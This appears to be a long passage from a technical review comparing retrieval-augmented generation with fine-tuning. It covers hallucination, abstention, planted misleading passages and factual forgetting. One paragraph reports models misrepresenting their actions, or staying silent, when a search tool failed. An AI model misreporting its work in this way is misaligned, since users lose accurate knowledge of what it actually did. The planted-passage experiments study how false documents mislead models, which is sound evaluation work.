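Even a model that keeps to its documents can overstate them. After Mohammadi added the sentence about using only the reference material, most of the remaining errors were overstatements. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became a statement that the required English score was 6.5, which could lead a student to rule out a programme that accepts less. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as judge, found unsupported additions in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger judge, found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers.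 These figures are approximate, because Mohammadi's labels matched the judges' labels less often on overstatement than on whether the model had answered at all.

Standard measures of faithfulness can also penalise good answers. RAGAS, a widely used tool, scores an answer by the share of its statements that the context supports. Mohammadi tried it on twenty answers, and all scored below full marks, including five that Mohammadi considered faultless. One reason is that RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. A developer who tuned a RAG system to raise this score could end up training it not to say when information is missing.

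### When the documents are wrong

Telling a model to abstain if the context is insufficient gives little protection against a false passage, because a false passage can look sufficient. Setiawan tested this by asking three small models (3.8 to 8 billion weights) the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the supportive condition, all five passages contained the answer. In the missing condition, none did, although the search had ranked them highly. In the misleading condition, Setiawan took a passage containing the answer, replaced the answer with a false one, and added four passages that didn't contain the true answer. In the passage for a question about who sang a song, for example, only the name changed, from "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer".

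Setiawan told the models to abstain if the context was insufficient, and they answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence. With a misleading passage, they answered 41.6% of the questions on average. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct. Setiawan also tried other ways of making the models abstain.

| Method | Answered with misleading passages | Answered with supportive passages |
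|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain if context is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| The same, with reasoning first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the closed-book answer differs | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the closed-book answer | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Even when the passages were good, the plain instruction turned 378 answers into abstentions, of which about 205 had been wrong and 173 right. Under the scoring rule in the previous section, this is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is penalized by more than 173/205, or about 0.84 points, for each point a right answer earns.

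The last two methods compare the documents with the answer the model gives without them. They catch far more false passages but also discard many good answers, because the models' own answers are unreliable. Without documents, the models answered only 12% of the questions in the misleading test correctly. The experiment therefore mostly measures whether a model accepts a false passage when it can't answer the question correctly on its own.

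A true knowledge conflict arises when the passage contradicts something the model does know. Setiawan describes how the evidence on models' responses to such conflicts has changed. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models tended to keep their memorised answers. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that models readily gave up a memorised answer when the contradicting text was coherent and convincing. This is useful to a developer when the handbook has changed since the model's training but harmful when the handbook is wrong, so no general rule about trusting documents or memory can serve both cases.

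Checking documents against each other can reveal false information without relying on the model's memory. The models in Setiawan's study abstained on 81.7% of misleading cases from HotpotQA, whose questions link several facts, compared with 52.4% for simpler questions from Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that a false name in a linked question often conflicts with the surrounding facts. Retrieving a second independent source could create a similar conflict, but Setiawan leaves that test to future work and hasn't tried larger models. In a company's own collection, it is usually easier to delete superseded documents and show the model each passage's date.

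### Error rates in commercial products

Companies began selling RAG tools to lawyers with promises of reliable citations. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested several of these tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, on more than 200 legal questions for *Hallucination-Free?*. Each tool hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source, even a real case, that didn't support it.

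Do Rosario and colleagues found much lower rates in August 2026. They loaded 1,000 documents into three commercial products and asked each product 1,000 short factual questions three times. Without the documents, GPT-5.4 got a little over 55% of the questions wrong, while the three products got 2–3% wrong.

| System | Right | Abstained | Answered when the documents lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
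| OpenAI RAG | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemini RAG | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | not applicable |

The last column comes from 18 questions whose answers were missing from the collection. Over three rounds, the three products gave 74 answers to these questions, and 29 (39%) were wrong. Gemini answered nearly every time. These questions were under 2% of the test but accounted for about 13% of the three products' errors. A company whose collection has more gaps should therefore expect a higher error rate, particularly on private matters that a model can't know from pretraining.

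The authors work for CustomGPT.ai, one of the three vendors, although their penalty-based score ranks OpenAI's product first and their own last. Only the OpenAI and Gemini products were instructed to decline when the documents had no answer. Gemini's low abstention rate is all the more striking given that instruction.

The 2–3% figure and the legal tools' 17–33% come from tasks of different difficulty, so the gap between them doesn't measure two years of progress. In the newer study, Do Rosario and colleagues collected one document for each question, and 98% of the questions had a short answer stated in that document. A legal question may require finding several cases, working out which still apply and combining them. The newer result is closer to a best case for retrieval, and a developer with a harder collection needs to run their own audit.

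### With and without web search

Web search is retrieval from a collection that nobody has curated. In 2025, OpenAI published error rates for GPT-5 without web search, in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, and with it, in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. For gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before answering, the rates are the share of claims in long answers that are wrong.

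| Test | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search removed nearly three quarters of the errors in biographies but only about 40% of those in the other two tests. Biographies contain many dates, places and job titles, which are hard to memorise and easy to look up. On prompts from real ChatGPT use, the same model had a higher error rate even with search. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports errors in 4.5% of claims and at least one major error in 4.8% of answers. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* reported an error rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search in each of five fields, including law, tax and current events.

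Newer system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models, are less helpful on this point. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers only conversations that users flagged as containing errors, and it doesn't separate answers with search from answers without it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gives more right and more wrong answers, but a closed-book test doesn't measure the effect of adding search.

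Documents can help even when the model has probably seen the facts in training. Dige, Willes and Emerson, in *Evaluating RAG System Performance*, asked two versions of GPT-4 about news articles from late 2023. One version's training data ended before the articles appeared and the other's ended after. Without retrieval, the older version scored 0.292 and the newer one 0.377, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely an answer matches the reference. With retrieval, they scored 0.500 and 0.514. Supplying the articles thus raised the older version's score by more than twice as much as newer training data did, and it reduced the gap between the versions from 0.085 to 0.014.

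A search tool can also fail. The model then answers from its weights while the user assumes that it looked something up. OpenAI tests this by making every call to the search tool return an error. GPT-5.2 Thinking misrepresented what it had done in 9.1% of such cases. In a similar test in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing search ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A developer doesn't have to rely on the model to report a failed search, because the software can detect the failure and notify the user.

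## Deciding whether missing facts should be retrieved or trained in

A developer whose model lacks certain facts can retrieve them for each question or train them into the weights. Training allows shorter prompts and faster answers and removes the need for a search system, but unlike retrieval, it can make the model forget things it had learned. Most studies that compare the two methods count correct answers about the new facts. Fewer measure what the model forgot, and hardly any distinguish false answers from abstentions.

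Developers mostly train facts into a model by one of two methods. Continued pretraining trains the model to predict the next token in the new documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on questions and answers, which a language model usually writes from the documents.

### Early results in favour of retrieval

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compared RAG with continued pretraining on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, Llama 2 and Orca 2. To test facts the models could not have seen, they had GPT-4 write 910 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia text about events in the United States between August and November 2023. Without either method, Mistral answered 48.1% correctly, well above the 25% expected from guessing, partly because older knowledge helps with some questions about recent events. Continued pretraining raised its score to 50.4%,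 and RAG raised it to 87.5%.

Training lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 35.3% to 21.9%. When Ovadia and colleagues trained on ten paraphrases of each passage, accuracy rose to 39.2% for Llama 2 and 58.8% for Mistral. Accuracy increased steadily with the number of paraphrases. They argue that a model can memorise a sentence without being able to use the fact in it, so it needs to be trained on the fact in many wordings.

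They also tested five school and university subjects from the MMLU benchmark, much of which was probably covered in the models' pretraining data. RAG had a smaller lead on these subjects but still beat continued pretraining in 28 of 30 comparisons.

The study favoured retrieval in one respect, because each question about current events came from a single passage in the search collection. It also left out SFT. Ovadia and colleagues suspected that forgetting had lowered the trained models' scores but did not test for it. One of their results suggests that it did. When both used retrieval, the trained Mistral scored 81.0%, 6.5 points below the original model, so training seems to have made it worse at using documents.

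### Why SFT won on the events of 2024

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, added SFT to the comparison, and it came first. They wrote more than 10,000 four-option questions about events in 2024, each meant to require combining several facts. The results for Mistral-7B look like this beside the earlier ones:

| Mistral-7B | 2023 events | 2024 events |
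|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Continued pretraining | 50.4% | 32.0% |
| RAG | 87.5% | 65.4% |
| SFT | not tested | 81.3% |

Two versions of Llama 2 gave the same order. SFT led RAG by 16 points on one and 13 on the other.

This comparison does not show that facts are better trained in than retrieved, because the SFT models were also trained to answer this kind of multiple-choice question. Yang and colleagues gave them a classification head, an added output layer that scores the four options, and trained them for 20 passes to pick the right one. The RAG models received no training. They were given three worked examples and the retrieved text, and their answer was the option letter with the highest probability.

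The training and test questions also came from the same texts. The researchers cut the event descriptions into pieces of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, and had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 each write two questions about every piece. They trained on DeepSeek-R1's questions and tested on GPT-4's. The pieces were so short that the two sets of questions must often have covered the same facts. This setup is reasonable, since a company would also write training questions about its own documents. But it measures recall of facts covered in training, and doesn't show how well the model would recall a fact that no training question covered.

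Training on thousands of machine-written questions may also teach a model to spot the right option by its length or tone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SFT can mix up learning facts with learning the patterns of a task. Results on their other dataset, QASC, suggest that learning the patterns matters. On its physics questions, SFT raised Mistral's score from 35.4% to 80.6%, whereas continued pretraining on 17 million science sentences raised it only to 36.2%. A useful control would have been to train the same head on questions about unrelated events and test it on the original questions, since any improvement over the untouched model would have come from learning the patterns of the task.

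The study includes no test of general ability, so it doesn't measure what the SFT models forgot. It also can't measure a hallucination rate, because the models could only choose among four options and couldn't abstain or write their own answers.

### Memorised answers and usable facts

A fine-tuned model can memorise an answer without learning the fact behind it. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) showed this by training three OpenAI models and two Google models through the companies' own commercial fine-tuning services, with up to 30 passes over questions about news, invented people, medical guidelines and programming.

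The OpenAI models memorised nearly all the training answers about news and invented people. When Wu and colleagues reworded the news questions, GPT-4o mini still got 98% right, but GPT-4o got only 56%. Learning how much two invented people weighed hardly helped any model identify which was heavier. Renamed programming functions were harder still, as the models could reproduce the new names but used them correctly in code only 6–18% of the time. Across all five models, accuracy on altered questions averaged 37% for new facts and 19% for facts that replaced old ones.

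Some of the training produced hallucinations. GPT-4o learned that the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on September 8, 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit. When asked about the same day in a later year that had not yet come, it again answered 103 degrees. The OpenAI models responded correctly to at most 10% of the questions altered in this way.

The Google models memorised almost nothing about the news or the invented people. This may be due more to the training service than to the models, since the researchers kept the default settings and the companies disclosed little about their methods. All five models are now out of date, and the study did not compare the results with RAG or test for forgetting. Its altered questions are still worth copying. A developer who trains facts in should ask about each fact in new words, in combination with other facts, and with a detail changed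 so that the learned answer becomes false.

### Small collections, with a check on old abilities

In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) avoided the multiple-choice problem by having the model write its answers and a second model grade them. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat, whose training data ends in September 2022, on 468 questions about 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024.

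Retrieving the single best-matching article worked almost as well as always supplying the right one. Retrieving five shorter pieces worked much less well. Continued pretraining on the bare articles brought a modest gain, but accuracy kept rising as the researchers added rewrites in simplified, encyclopaedic, terse and question-and-answer styles. The trained model came close to whole-article retrieval with all four styles, but was closer to retrieving five shorter pieces when the question-and-answer style was left out. GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and many of the rewrites, so some of the best result may come from similar wording. Llama 2 could also write useful rewrites itself, which matters to developers who can't send documents to an outside company.

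The researchers tracked forgetting with seven benchmarks of reading, science and common sense. Short training runs raised the average score, perhaps because the scoring method favours models that behave more like plain pretrained ones. The average tended to fall as the amount of training text grew.

Retrieval lowered scores on these benchmarks more than all but one of the training methods did. Abonizio and colleagues searched the news collection for every benchmark question and put the result in the prompt, so even a question about elementary science was paired with an unrelated news story. The user gets worse answers, but the model hasn't forgotten anything. A system that searches only when a question concerns the documents would avoid most of this loss.

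### Training a model to answer as if it had the document

Prompt distillation is a form of self-distillation in which a model learns to give, without a document, the answers it would give with the document in its prompt. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, apply it in three steps:

1. The model reads a document and writes varied questions and answers about it.
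2. A frozen copy, the teacher, sees the document, the question and the answer, and gives a probability to every possible next token at each point in the answer.
3. A second copy with a LoRA adapter, the student, sees the same question and answer without the document. Training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss is the average, over the tokens of the answer, of

KL( teacher, given the document ‖ student, not given it ).

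Ordinary SFT pushes the model towards the one token in the example answer, even where other wordings would be just as good. In this method, if the document makes no difference to the next token, the two copies already make the same prediction and there is nothing to change. Kujanpää and colleagues argue that this is why the method disturbs less of what the model had already learned.

They tested it on 4,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, newspaper stories, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, with about 200 documents of each kind. For each test question, they generated 30 training questions using a model that was not shown the test questions. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first column averages accuracy over the four kinds of document, and the second averages it over six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

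| Method | New facts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| RAG | 89.2% | 38.3% with retrieval off |
| SFT | 80.7% | 31.9% |
| Prompt distillation | 88.4% | 34.0% |
| The same, mixed with general instructions | 87.8% | 37.2% |
| The mixed version, with more questions and one pass | 90.5% | 37.9% |

SFT lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by 6.4 points, and the model still learned fewer of the new facts. Plain prompt distillation nearly matched retrieval but lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 4.3 points. In the last two rows, half of each training batch was general instructions, on which a second KL penalty kept the student close to its original outputs. The strongest evidence here for training facts in comes from the version in the last row, which used 200 training questions for each test question. It slightly outscored retrieval and lost only 0.4 points on MMLU-Pro.

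Retrieval still did better on HotpotQA, where each question draws on two paragraphs. Llama scored 79.5% with RAG and at most 73.7% with prompt distillation alone, and the gap for Qwen2.5-14B was about ten points. Each training question concerned a single paragraph, so better training questions might narrow the gap. The study didn't report abstentions, and a drop in the average MMLU-Pro score doesn't show which older facts, if any, the model now gets wrong.

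Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, changed the method so that the student writes the answers during training, which makes the data on-policy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 200,000 tokens of articles about natural disasters in 2025. The self-distilled model got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% after SFT, 9% after continued pretraining and 91% for an untouched model that was always given the right article. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the self-distilled model scored 98%, compared with 80% after SFT.

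Shenfeld and colleagues also graded answers more leniently, requiring only some correct information and no false statements. This grade comes closer to measuring hallucination than plain accuracy does. SFT passed on 95% of questions, and both the new method and the model given the right article passed on all of them. But a real search engine would sometimes miss the right article, so the retrieval figures are an upper bound. They report general benchmarks only for models trained on skills, so their results don't show how training on the disaster articles affected the model's general abilities. Their method took about four times as long to train as SFT.

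*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) compares many versions of self-distillation and reports that SFT gained the most accuracy on most new tasks. Most self-distillation settings kept more general ability than SFT for the amount they learned.

### Larger collections

Training looks less attractive when the facts come from many thousands of documents. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *RING*, used 170,000 news documents from June and July 2025, about 340 million tokens. RING is their own system. It keeps the original model, adds a trainable copy of some of its layers to hold the news, and uses RL to teach the model to write out a remembered passage before answering. These are the results for Qwen3-8B in English:

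| Method | Right answers | Seconds before the answer starts |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 6.8% | 0.30 |
| LoRA | 21.4% | 0.34 |
| Training all weights | 26.9% | 0.39 |
| RAG, one document | 33.8% | 1.81 |
| RAG, best three of ten after reranking | 39.5% | 4.05 |
| RING | 35.1% | 0.40 |

Ordinary training trailed the best retrieval system by more than 12 points. RING, which needed three stages of training, came closer. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it beat that system in English, 41.2% to 38.3%, but not in Chinese.

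Adding the news in batches caused the model to forget. When Xu and colleagues trained all the weights on one batch after another, accuracy fell from about 27% to about 12% after 100,000 documents. Mixing older data into each batch helped, but accuracy ended at around 18%. RING stayed above 30%. The experiment measured accuracy on the news facts, not the model's general abilities.

A model may also lose more of its general abilities as the training text grows. *SPA* (2026) reports that a model largely kept its scores on four general benchmarks after training on 11 million tokens of generated text, but scored lower after training on 455 million. The larger set came from different sources, so size may not be the only cause, and the experiment deliberately left out the general text that is usually mixed in to limit such losses. The quality of the training text also matters. In *Industrial-Instruction*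 (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 0.05 points on MMLU after training on one set of questions about a company's technical reports, and 1.26 points after training on another.

Retrieval also worked well when the system had to search more than the relevant documents. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) compares RAG over about 10,000 documents with the best checkpoints from continued pretraining. RAG matched or beat those checkpoints on three models. It also recovered facts that the models had not learned in training, or had learned and then forgotten.

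### The conditions that favour each choice

Retrieval is the better starting point for most jobs because a failed attempt leaves the model unchanged. The case for training is strongest when a few hundred documents stay the same for a long time and people ask about them constantly.

Facts that change often are easier to keep current with retrieval. If a company's holiday allowance changes, it can replace one page in a retrieval system, but a model trained on the old figure has to be trained again. The *FineTuneBench* results also suggest that replacing a fact through training is harder than adding one. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) describes the same drawback in add-on memory modules that hold facts as weights, and its own design puts facts that need updating in a separate written store.

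Retrieval still needs a way to handle dates, because a search can return several answers that were each correct once. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) tests models on facts that changed during 2024 and 2025, such as the name of the world's richest person, which changed six times in the paper's records. The test also includes questions about older facts and common misconceptions, to detect damage from an update. Ordinary RAG and several training methods all did poorly. The paper's remedy ranks passages by date as well as subject and arranges them in a timeline before the model answers.

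Retrieval is better suited to answers that must show their source, because the system can link to the passage it used. A trained model can only write a citation from memory, which may be hallucinated. Even RING's remembered passages can distort the original, and Xu and colleagues suggest adding outside verification where citations must be exact.

The choice between retrieval and training depends partly on how many facts are missing. A thirty-page handbook may need neither method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends putting the whole collection of documents in the prompt when it fits. With a few hundred documents, the better training methods can match retrieval if someone generates enough varied questions about every document. At 170,000 documents, ordinary training fell well behind retrieval, and the developer would need a method as elaborate as RING.

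**Cost per question.** Retrieval adds a search and a longer prompt to every question, while most of the cost of training comes upfront. If training costs T and saves s per question, it breaks even after T/s questions. Suppose preparing, training and testing the model costs $3,000, and retrieval adds 3,000 tokens to each prompt at $0.20 per million tokens. Retrieval then costs an extra $0.0006 per question, ignoring the search itself, and training breaks even after 5 million questions. If the documents change every month and the model has to be retrained each time, the company needs 5 million questions a month to break even. Speed can matter more than money. For example, a four-second wait may rule out the most accurate retrieval system in the table above for a voice assistant.

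**Whether the documents may be stored.** RAG needs a searchable copy of the collection whenever the model is in use. That can be impossible on a small offline device, or forbidden if the documents may not leave a particular building. Training removes the need for a separate copy, but Abonizio and colleagues note that large models can easily memorise a small set of documents in full, so a licence that forbids keeping copies may also rule out training on them. Retrieval is much safer when people can demand that their data be deleted, because the developer can remove a document from the collection but can't easily remove it from the weights. It is also much safer for confidential files, because a search system can check who is asking before it opens a salary record, whereas a model trained on that record might reveal it to anyone.

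## Training in new facts without corrupting old ones

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on facts a model doesn't know can make it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. These errors are both factual forgetting and hallucinations. Most of the damage happens as the model learns the new facts, which takes longer than learning how to answer. A developer who only wants to teach a format or style can therefore avoid nearly all of it, but one who wants the model to retain the new facts has to protect the old ones during training.

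### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Most later work on this problem builds on an experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of unfamiliar facts in the training data while keeping its size the same. To find out which facts the model already knew, they used a method called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). It tests the model on each question with ten prompts, each of which begins with four solved questions of the same kind. For each prompt, the model gives its most probable answer once and then 16 randomly sampled answers, which makes 170 answers per question.

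| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right under all ten prompts | Not needed | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right under some prompts | Not needed | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

For example, the model sometimes correctly named Punta Gorda as the capital of the Toledo District and sometimes named Belmopan, so that fact is MaybeKnown.

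The Unknown category seems to contain few facts that the model knew. After fine-tuning on other questions, the models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. The grading requires an exact match, which is slightly too strict. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers by hand, 90 were wrong and the rest were paraphrases or answers at a different level of detail.

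### Slow learning, then a loss

Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, on 6,142 questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and record labels. No person, place or answer in the test questions appeared in the training data, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the known examples much faster than the unknown ones. Its test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. With further training it learned the rest, and its test accuracy fell. A linear regression over all the runs gave

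accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples),

with accuracy in percent. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy.

Take a training set that is half known and half unknown. Suppose that at an early stop the model has learned 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones, which are 45% and 5% of the whole set. The predicted accuracy is

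36.9 + 7.3 × 0.45 − 8.3 × 0.05 = 39.8.

If training continues until the model has learned everything, the prediction becomes

36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 − 8.3 × 0.5 = 36.4.

The equation predicts that the extra training lowers accuracy by 3.4 points. In the actual half-and-half run, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. Both predicted accuracies are a few points too low, but the predicted fall is roughly right.

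The regression alone can't show that the unknown examples caused the fall in accuracy, because the model learns them late, when any other harm from long training would also appear. Gekhman and colleagues therefore removed the unknown examples and trained again. Accuracy then hardly fell, even after 50 passes. When training stopped early, removing them made almost no difference, so unknown examples do little harm until the model learns them.

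The largest loss came from training on unknown facts alone. The model trained this way answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early stop, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. Training on WeaklyKnown facts also lowered accuracy, from 95.0% to 73.5%.

Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on seven kinds of fact that were absent from the training data, compared with up to 14 points on the kinds that were present. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to generate answers not grounded in its existing knowledge. Later experiments point to a different cause.

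### Similar names and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts about places and creative works. They tested the model on HighlyKnown facts kept out of training. Accuracy peaked at 93% within the first two passes, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts, and stopped falling once the model had learned them. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion weights scored 11–12 points lower than when trained on known facts only.

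Such a loss has three common explanations. The first, limited capacity, is that the model can store only so much, so new facts push out old ones. The second, behaviour copying, is that every training example rewards giving an answer, whether or not the model knows it, so the model learns to answer without a basis. The third, interference, is that the model represents a new subject much as it represents an old one, so training that changes its answer about the new subject also changes its answer about the old one.

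To separate the possible causes, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that invented places lay in real countries. Some of the places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every invented fact of both kinds. With a million facts, the name-like places lowered the score on the held-out facts by 39 points, while the identifiers lowered it by no more than 4 at any scale. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. If capacity or a general habit of guessing were the cause, both kinds should have done similar damage.

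The researchers also made intermediate versions by replacing one or two pieces of each name with pieces of identifiers. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the invented places were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The loss after training on 10,000 facts rose with this similarity.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on known facts |
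|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

These results are strong evidence against limited capacity, because the model learned a million arbitrary facts and lost at most 4 points. They are weaker evidence against behaviour copying, because they rule out only a habit of guessing that applies to every question. A model might instead learn to guess only when a name looks like those in its training examples. Identifiers look nothing like "Milan", so this narrower habit would also preserve accuracy on real cities in the identifier runs.

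### The associative-memory formula

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference by treating the model's store of facts as an associative memory, which pairs keys with answers. The key for a subject is the list of numbers by which the model represents it. Each possible answer has a list of the same length, its direction. The memory W combines all the stored pairs, and the score of answer y for subject x is

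score = u(y) · W k(x),

where k(x) is the subject's key and u(y) is the answer's direction. The model gives the answer with the highest score. It forgets that Milan is in Italy when the score for Greece, or for some other country, overtakes the score for Italy.

Training on a new fact, such as Bergadena being in Greece, adjusts the same memory. One training step changes the score of answer y for Milan by

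η × [u(y) · (u(Greece) − ū)] × ρ.

- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.
- ū is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model now gives those answers for Bergadena. The bracket is therefore large for Greece at first and shrinks as the model learns the fact.
- ρ is the overlap between the keys of Bergadena and Milan. If it is zero, the step leaves Milan alone, however large the other terms are.

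Thousands of new facts push Milan's scores towards many different countries, and the pushes partly cancel. What remains grows like a random walk, with the square root of the number of facts. The chance of forgetting a fact is then roughly

g( m / (η √(S/d)) ).

The margin m is the lead that the right answer had over its closest alternative before fine-tuning. S is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old subject, and d is the length of the keys. The function g falls as its argument rises, so a fact with a wide margin is safer. Quadrupling the number of new facts doubles √S, which raises the risk as much as doubling the learning rate or halving the margin. The margin may also explain why accuracy falls most on weakly known facts. In the two larger models, accuracy fell by 18–19 points on MaybeKnown facts, much more than on HighlyKnown ones.

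The derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, but Kaplan and colleagues found that the representations of held-out places moved by about 11% when the model learned name-like places and 5% when it learned identifiers. It also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, whereas the experiments reused the same countries. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much forgetting they cause.

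Even that fails if the measured similarities are used directly in the formula. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give an S of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places can't give more than 10,000, since no squared similarity exceeds 1. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. A likely reason is that all of a model's representations share a large common component, which makes unrelated subjects look more alike than they are for this purpose. The formula helps explain the mechanism, but a developer can't use it to calculate a loss in advance.

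### Question wording and popular facts

Damage can spread through more than similar names. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, major and university. They taught a 1.5-billion-weight model about 2,000 of these people through continued pretraining, so they knew which facts it had seen. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes, using known facts for three and unknown facts for the fourth. Accuracy on the fourth attribute fell by more than half compared with training only on known facts. For universities, it fell from 44.2% to 17.9%. Accuracy on the other attributes fell much less.

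The mix within each attribute mattered more than the overall share of unknown facts. For instance, replacing a few known birth years with unknown ones did little harm as long as some known ones remained in the training data. When the researchers removed those too, even a small number of unknown facts did severe damage. A developer who has to teach a model new facts of some kind should therefore include known facts of the same kind.

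The damage also depended on how the questions were worded. When Dang and colleagues trained the model on a reasoning task with unknown facts, performance on that task fell by 25.6%. It fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, such as asking whether a birth year is even instead of odd, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. This is compatible with the Bergadena result, because Kaplan and colleagues used one question template and varied the names, while Dang and colleagues used one type of name and varied the wording.

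Dang and colleagues trace the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model weights the parts of its input. As the model learned unknown facts, it gave less weight to the person's name when producing an answer. Penalising changes in attention during training reduced the errors. But on a separate set of real-world questions, accuracy improved under the penalty even though attention to the names fell further, so less attention to the name can't be the whole explanation.

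In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which known facts models are most likely to get wrong after being taught new ones. They linked about 430,000 facts that share people, places or things, and called a fact popular if many others have the same answer. They then taught models false replacements, such as Lyon for the capital of France, and retested nearby facts that the models had answered correctly. All four models, which had 2 to 31 billion weights, were more likely to get popular facts wrong than rare ones.

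In the same study, similarity between names explained little of the forgetting. Known facts turned wrong 64% of the time when the two names were nearly identical, compared with about 35% when they were dissimilar, but near-identical names made up under 1% of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity by spelling, so this is only weak evidence against the interference account, which depends on how similarly the model represents the names. "Bergadena" and "Milan" hardly share any letters, but the model could still represent them similarly. A proper test would compare the model's representations of the names in these 139,000 pairs.

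The study also replaced facts with false ones instead of adding new ones, and it found far more forgetting than the other experiments did. After 100 false updates, Qwen3.5-9B got about 90% of previously correct questions wrong, even though those questions shared no person, place or thing with the updates. The training probably disrupted the model's recall in general, so the ranking of popular and rare facts may not hold under gentler training.

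### Remedies when the new facts are incidental

Instruction data often contains facts the developer doesn't need to teach. Early stopping is the easiest protection against learning them. The developer tests the model on known questions after each pass through the data and keeps the version with the highest score. Gekhman and colleagues found that this version had learned few of the unknown facts. Early stopping works less well for a mixture of tasks, because each task may have a different best stopping point.

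Filtering removes the unknown facts before training and allows longer training, but it requires checking every example. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model answers to sort their whole dataset. It is also harder to filter long answers, which may each contain several facts.

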